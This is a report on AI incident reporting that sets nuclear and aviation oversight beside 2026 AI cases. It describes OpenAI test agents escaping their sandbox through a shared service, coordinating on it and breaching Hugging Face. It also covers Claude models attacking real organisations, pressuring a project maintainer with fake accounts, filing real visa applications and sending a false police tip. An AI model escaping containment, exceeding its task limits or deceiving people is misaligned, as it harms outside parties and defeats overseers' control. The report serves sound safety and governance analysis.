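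In November, the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, to novel or safety-significant issues. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman supported the rule (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). But someone has to decide in advance which issues are significant, and may judge wrongly. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was not on the list of "safety-related" equipment, so the plant's quality checks did not cover it.

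The most disputed proposal concerns everyday radiation rather than accidents. Plants must currently keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC wants to replace this principle with requirements graded by dose and keep the existing limits. The proposal would also change the rules on monitoring and reporting doses. In its letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports efficient regulation in general but asks whether the NRC has studied the combined effect of so many changes on safety and independent oversight. The question is fair because changes that are harmless individually could together remove checks that compensated for one another's weaknesses.

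Supporters can point out that 90 of 95 US reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025 (NEI Magazine, *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*). But this record depends partly on the oversight that the NRC is revising. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 resulted from inspection findings, and the plant had issued no event report for one of those eight. With fewer inspections, the NRC might count fewer precursors even if the plants were no safer. In its review of 2025, the NRC (2026) gave itself the lowest rating for completing its basic inspections. It attributed this to a government shutdown and did not regard it as the start of a trend.

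## How AI developers use the same defences

AI developers also test and monitor their models and report incidents, but no agency inspects their work as the NRC inspects reactors. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers themselves. In the best-documented cases, a model being tested acted on real systems outside the test.

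### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, and had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. OpenAI's technical report describes how they used this service as a message board and to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents were on the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

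The isolation failed because every agent could reach the same service. Sharing messages then made each discovery more dangerous. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will. Usually only one or two will escape if the agents are separate, but if they can leave each other notes, one discovery may let all of them escape.

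OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought the service down, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders of the July response had not understood that the agents were communicating.

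The test contributed to the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Removing tasks without a known solution would probably have given the agents less reason to look elsewhere.

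Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which was a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI had an alert about separate activity inside its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left, and on 20 July the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the test runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had this defence for its customers' agents but had not applied it to a more capable model in testing.

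### Four cases from one evaluator

All four cases that Anthropic found in its records came from security exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, a Claude model was told to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were also told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations.

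In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model copied several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. The public registry's security system then removed the package. A different model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real.

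Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had no reliable process for checking that the environment was sealed and no live monitoring that could have stopped these runs. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. A single misunderstanding between two companies could therefore affect four models over several months, much as a common cause can disable several safeguards in a reactor.

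Anthropic looked for the problem only after OpenAI disclosed its own, which shows what reporting can achieve. But OpenAI published voluntarily. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three cases.

### Tests with access to live websites

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and said no harm had resulted. Because the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, the test depended heavily on the model's own restraint, which failed. The maintainer's review appears to have been an important remaining barrier.

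In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a group of less serious cases. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) gives details of one, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August, and adds that the department had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered.

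In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

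Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them. The spam filter prevented harm but did not alert anyone to the model's behaviour. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of, so a short list of permitted actions would have been safer. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

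### How long detection took

The table compares the company cases, using 2026 dates.

| Case | Event | Developer found it | Affected party heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations it could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September |
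| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October |
| Police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |

Philadelphia's police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time and told the police within about two weeks of finding it. In the first three security cases, detection similarly took up to three months, and notification then took three days. A law that starts its deadline when the company discovers an incident can shorten only the delay in notification, so better monitoring is needed to detect incidents sooner.

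The Hugging Face case looks quick in the table because the period starts with the break-in. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the late-May warning to understand the problem. Anthropic also missed an early sign, a single visa application in May. If it had noticed that application and corrected the test, it could probably have prevented the 19 in August.

### What developers must report

By late 2026, developers faced several sets of rules with very different thresholds.

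| Rules | Main events covered | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Certain events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Serious safety incidents, in a law that builds on California's | 72 hours |
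| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Agents overriding their operators' controls, and near misses | None binding, as the practices are voluntary |

The EU code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which seems to include the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to GovAI. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI mainly blames. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those placed on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to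 release this one. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the rules might cover some of the activity.

The US practices are better suited to such cases because they concern training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits on its task or measures meant to keep people in control. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent into an action, the agencies treat that action as instructed, so it does not count as the main cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

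The Hugging Face attack clearly fits this definition of a control incident. An earlier event, on 8 May, looks like a near miss, because an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around its internet restrictions and failed. The police tip is less clear. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, but the definition includes implicit policies, and it is reasonable to assume an implicit ban on sending false evidence to the police. The four security cases are also debatable, since Anthropic had told the models to break into something and had set no limits on where they could look.

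The document sets out ten practices, several of which address failures from the summer. It advises developers to state the limits of each task, restrict communication between agents, test their monitors and verify containment before restarting. OpenAI had restarted its tests in July without recognising the wider containment problem. According to Hoefer, the White House has also said developers must disclose incidents immediately and has assigned an official to design a disclosure process.

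### Why the Hugging Face case fell below California's threshold

California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. That is a reasonable reading of SB 53, which defines four types of critical safety incident.

One is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury. Another is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. The Hugging Face case partly fits the second description, but nobody was hurt.

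The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests damage near that level.

The remaining type, which is the most debatable, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents got around controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not escape. But whether they deceived OpenAI is debatable, and officials would also have had to find a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

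The threshold means companies don't have to report every odd result, but it also excludes many reports that could help prevent a catastrophe. If aviation authorities had collected reports only of crashes, they would have had no reports of helicopters passing under airliners near Reagan National.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends seven ways to close such gaps. The table's second column relates each to an event in 2026 or a practice in an older industry.

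| Recommendation | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The failed attempt on 8 May came more than two months before the attack |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Most of the 2026 cases happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of the most serious events | The developers negotiated the terms of the 2026 inquiries |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI confirmed its part |
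| Specify what data developers must keep | Stored transcripts let Anthropic find a case from January |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | NASA's aviation scheme offers pilots limited protection |
| Require repair plans, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Nobody carried out the working group's plan to move Route 4 |

Legal liability is a serious obstacle to candid reports. Hoefer notes that a report useful to engineers may be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, because it sets out what the company knew and when. Legal protection could encourage honesty, but aviation's protections mostly cover individual pilots and controllers. A developer, by contrast, decides how much to spend on safety, and broad immunity would weaken its reasons to spend more. US law offers a narrower model, which keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits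 but lets claimants prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI could keep an investigator's analysis out of such suits while still allowing the developer to be held liable for harm.

Secrecy can also be justified. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report because they asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But outsiders then have to trust the company's account. Casar objected that, while Anthropic withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could check its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the July cases. Developers could protect the victims and still allow an independent check by giving full records to an investigator in confidence and publishing a shorter account.

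The reporting burden depends on how broadly a law defines a near miss. If a developer carried out 100 million runs a year and one in 10,000 contained a near miss, it would have to file 10,000 reports a year, or about 27 a day. Regulators could ask for totals for the common kinds and full accounts of the worst. That would require an agreed severity scale, which the US agencies list as future work.

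### Public records of AI incidents

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and has editors review them, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news stories. These databases are useful for finding harms that outsiders have noticed, but much less useful for finding events inside a company. A database that relied on news stories could not have included the police tip until October, or Anthropic's January case until September.

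As with aviation reports, the number of entries is a poor measure of danger, partly because it depends on how much journalists write about AI. News stories also rarely contain enough technical detail to establish a cause.

Developers' own publications fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* lists findings by month, but the company decides which to include. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers and wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious in depth.

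Researchers who looked for 307 AI incidents in official company filings found only four, so analysts cannot use filings to check how many incidents the databases have missed. This does not show that companies hid the rest, since they may have had no duty to mention them.

### Whether aviation and nuclear power are good models

The older industries' methods depend on conditions that AI developers may not share, such as a stable design. Airlines have flown the A320 since 1988, so a lesson about its controls can remain useful for decades. Anthropic's four security cases involved four different models within about half a year, and OpenAI stopped all work on its research model two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. Lessons about how a particular model reasons may soon be out of date, but those about its surroundings last longer, because a sealed test environment or a clear rule for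 escalating alerts can also help with the next model.

Regulators also approve airliners only for certain speeds, heights and runways, whereas customers can ask a general AI model for almost anything. Even Anthropic's security tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic thinks other such gaps probably remain.

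However, operators can narrow what an agent is able to do for a particular job. An agent that can only read a shop's orders and issue refunds of up to £50 cannot submit a visa application, even if the underlying model could do so elsewhere. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, argues in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have and which actions need approval. The comparison with aviation therefore fits a restricted agent much better than a general model.

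Agreed criteria for what counts as an AI failure are only beginning to emerge. Regulators can compare engine shutdowns across airlines because everyone recognises a shutdown. The US definition of a control incident depends on words such as "significant" and "implicit", so two companies could count the same behaviour differently. Developers could start by counting events that are easier to define, such as an agent reaching a network that its operator meant to block. Aviation has not fully solved this problem either, since the NTSB is still asking the FAA for a common definition of a dangerous encounter.

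AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Anthropic's more generous agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. Both arrangements produce better evidence than a company's unaided account, but they depend on the company's consent. Governments could change this by law.

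The least favourable condition for AI developers is the short time they have to learn. Most aircraft faults do not adapt to a repair, but a capable agent with an unfinished task may search for a way around one. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and agents found new ones within two days. Models also change every few months, often before investigators have finished studying the previous version. Companies can gain time by pausing work. Anthropic paused its security tests after the July discoveries, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair them. A company that pauses can fall behind competitors that continue, so companies may find it hard to stop for long without a rule that applies to all of them.

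### Complete logs and replay

AI developers also have some advantages over airlines. A flight recorder stores measurements and voices, but a developer can keep everything a model read, wrote and did through its tools. Investigators can restart the same model from a chosen point in the record, change one detail and see whether it acts differently. They can repeat this hundreds of times, whereas air accident investigators cannot rerun an accident with the same crew in the same state of mind.

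Anthropic used this method on its first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when investigators added clues that it had no authorisation. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The research model that had stopped on its own in the real incident continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

This last result would be hard to obtain in any older industry. Nuclear analysts have to use a model of the plant to estimate how likely a near miss was to become an accident. An AI developer can sometimes measure something similar by replaying the near miss and counting the bad outcomes.

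Replay also led Anthropic to correct its first explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Even a complete log of a model's written reasoning therefore does not fully explain why it acted.

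Models' outputs vary from run to run, so replaying an incident gives a range of outcomes. Investigators must also simulate the outside world, because they cannot attack the victim again. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do serious harm about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models were willing only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. In a real situation they might be willing less often, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too.

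Replay works only while the developer still has the model. OpenAI moved the versions related to its research model into restricted storage, where they remain available for study. Rules on preserving evidence should therefore cover the exact version of the model and its test environment as well as the logs. Outside investigators also need permission to run the model in that environment, because they cannot otherwise repeat a company's experiments on a model it has never released.
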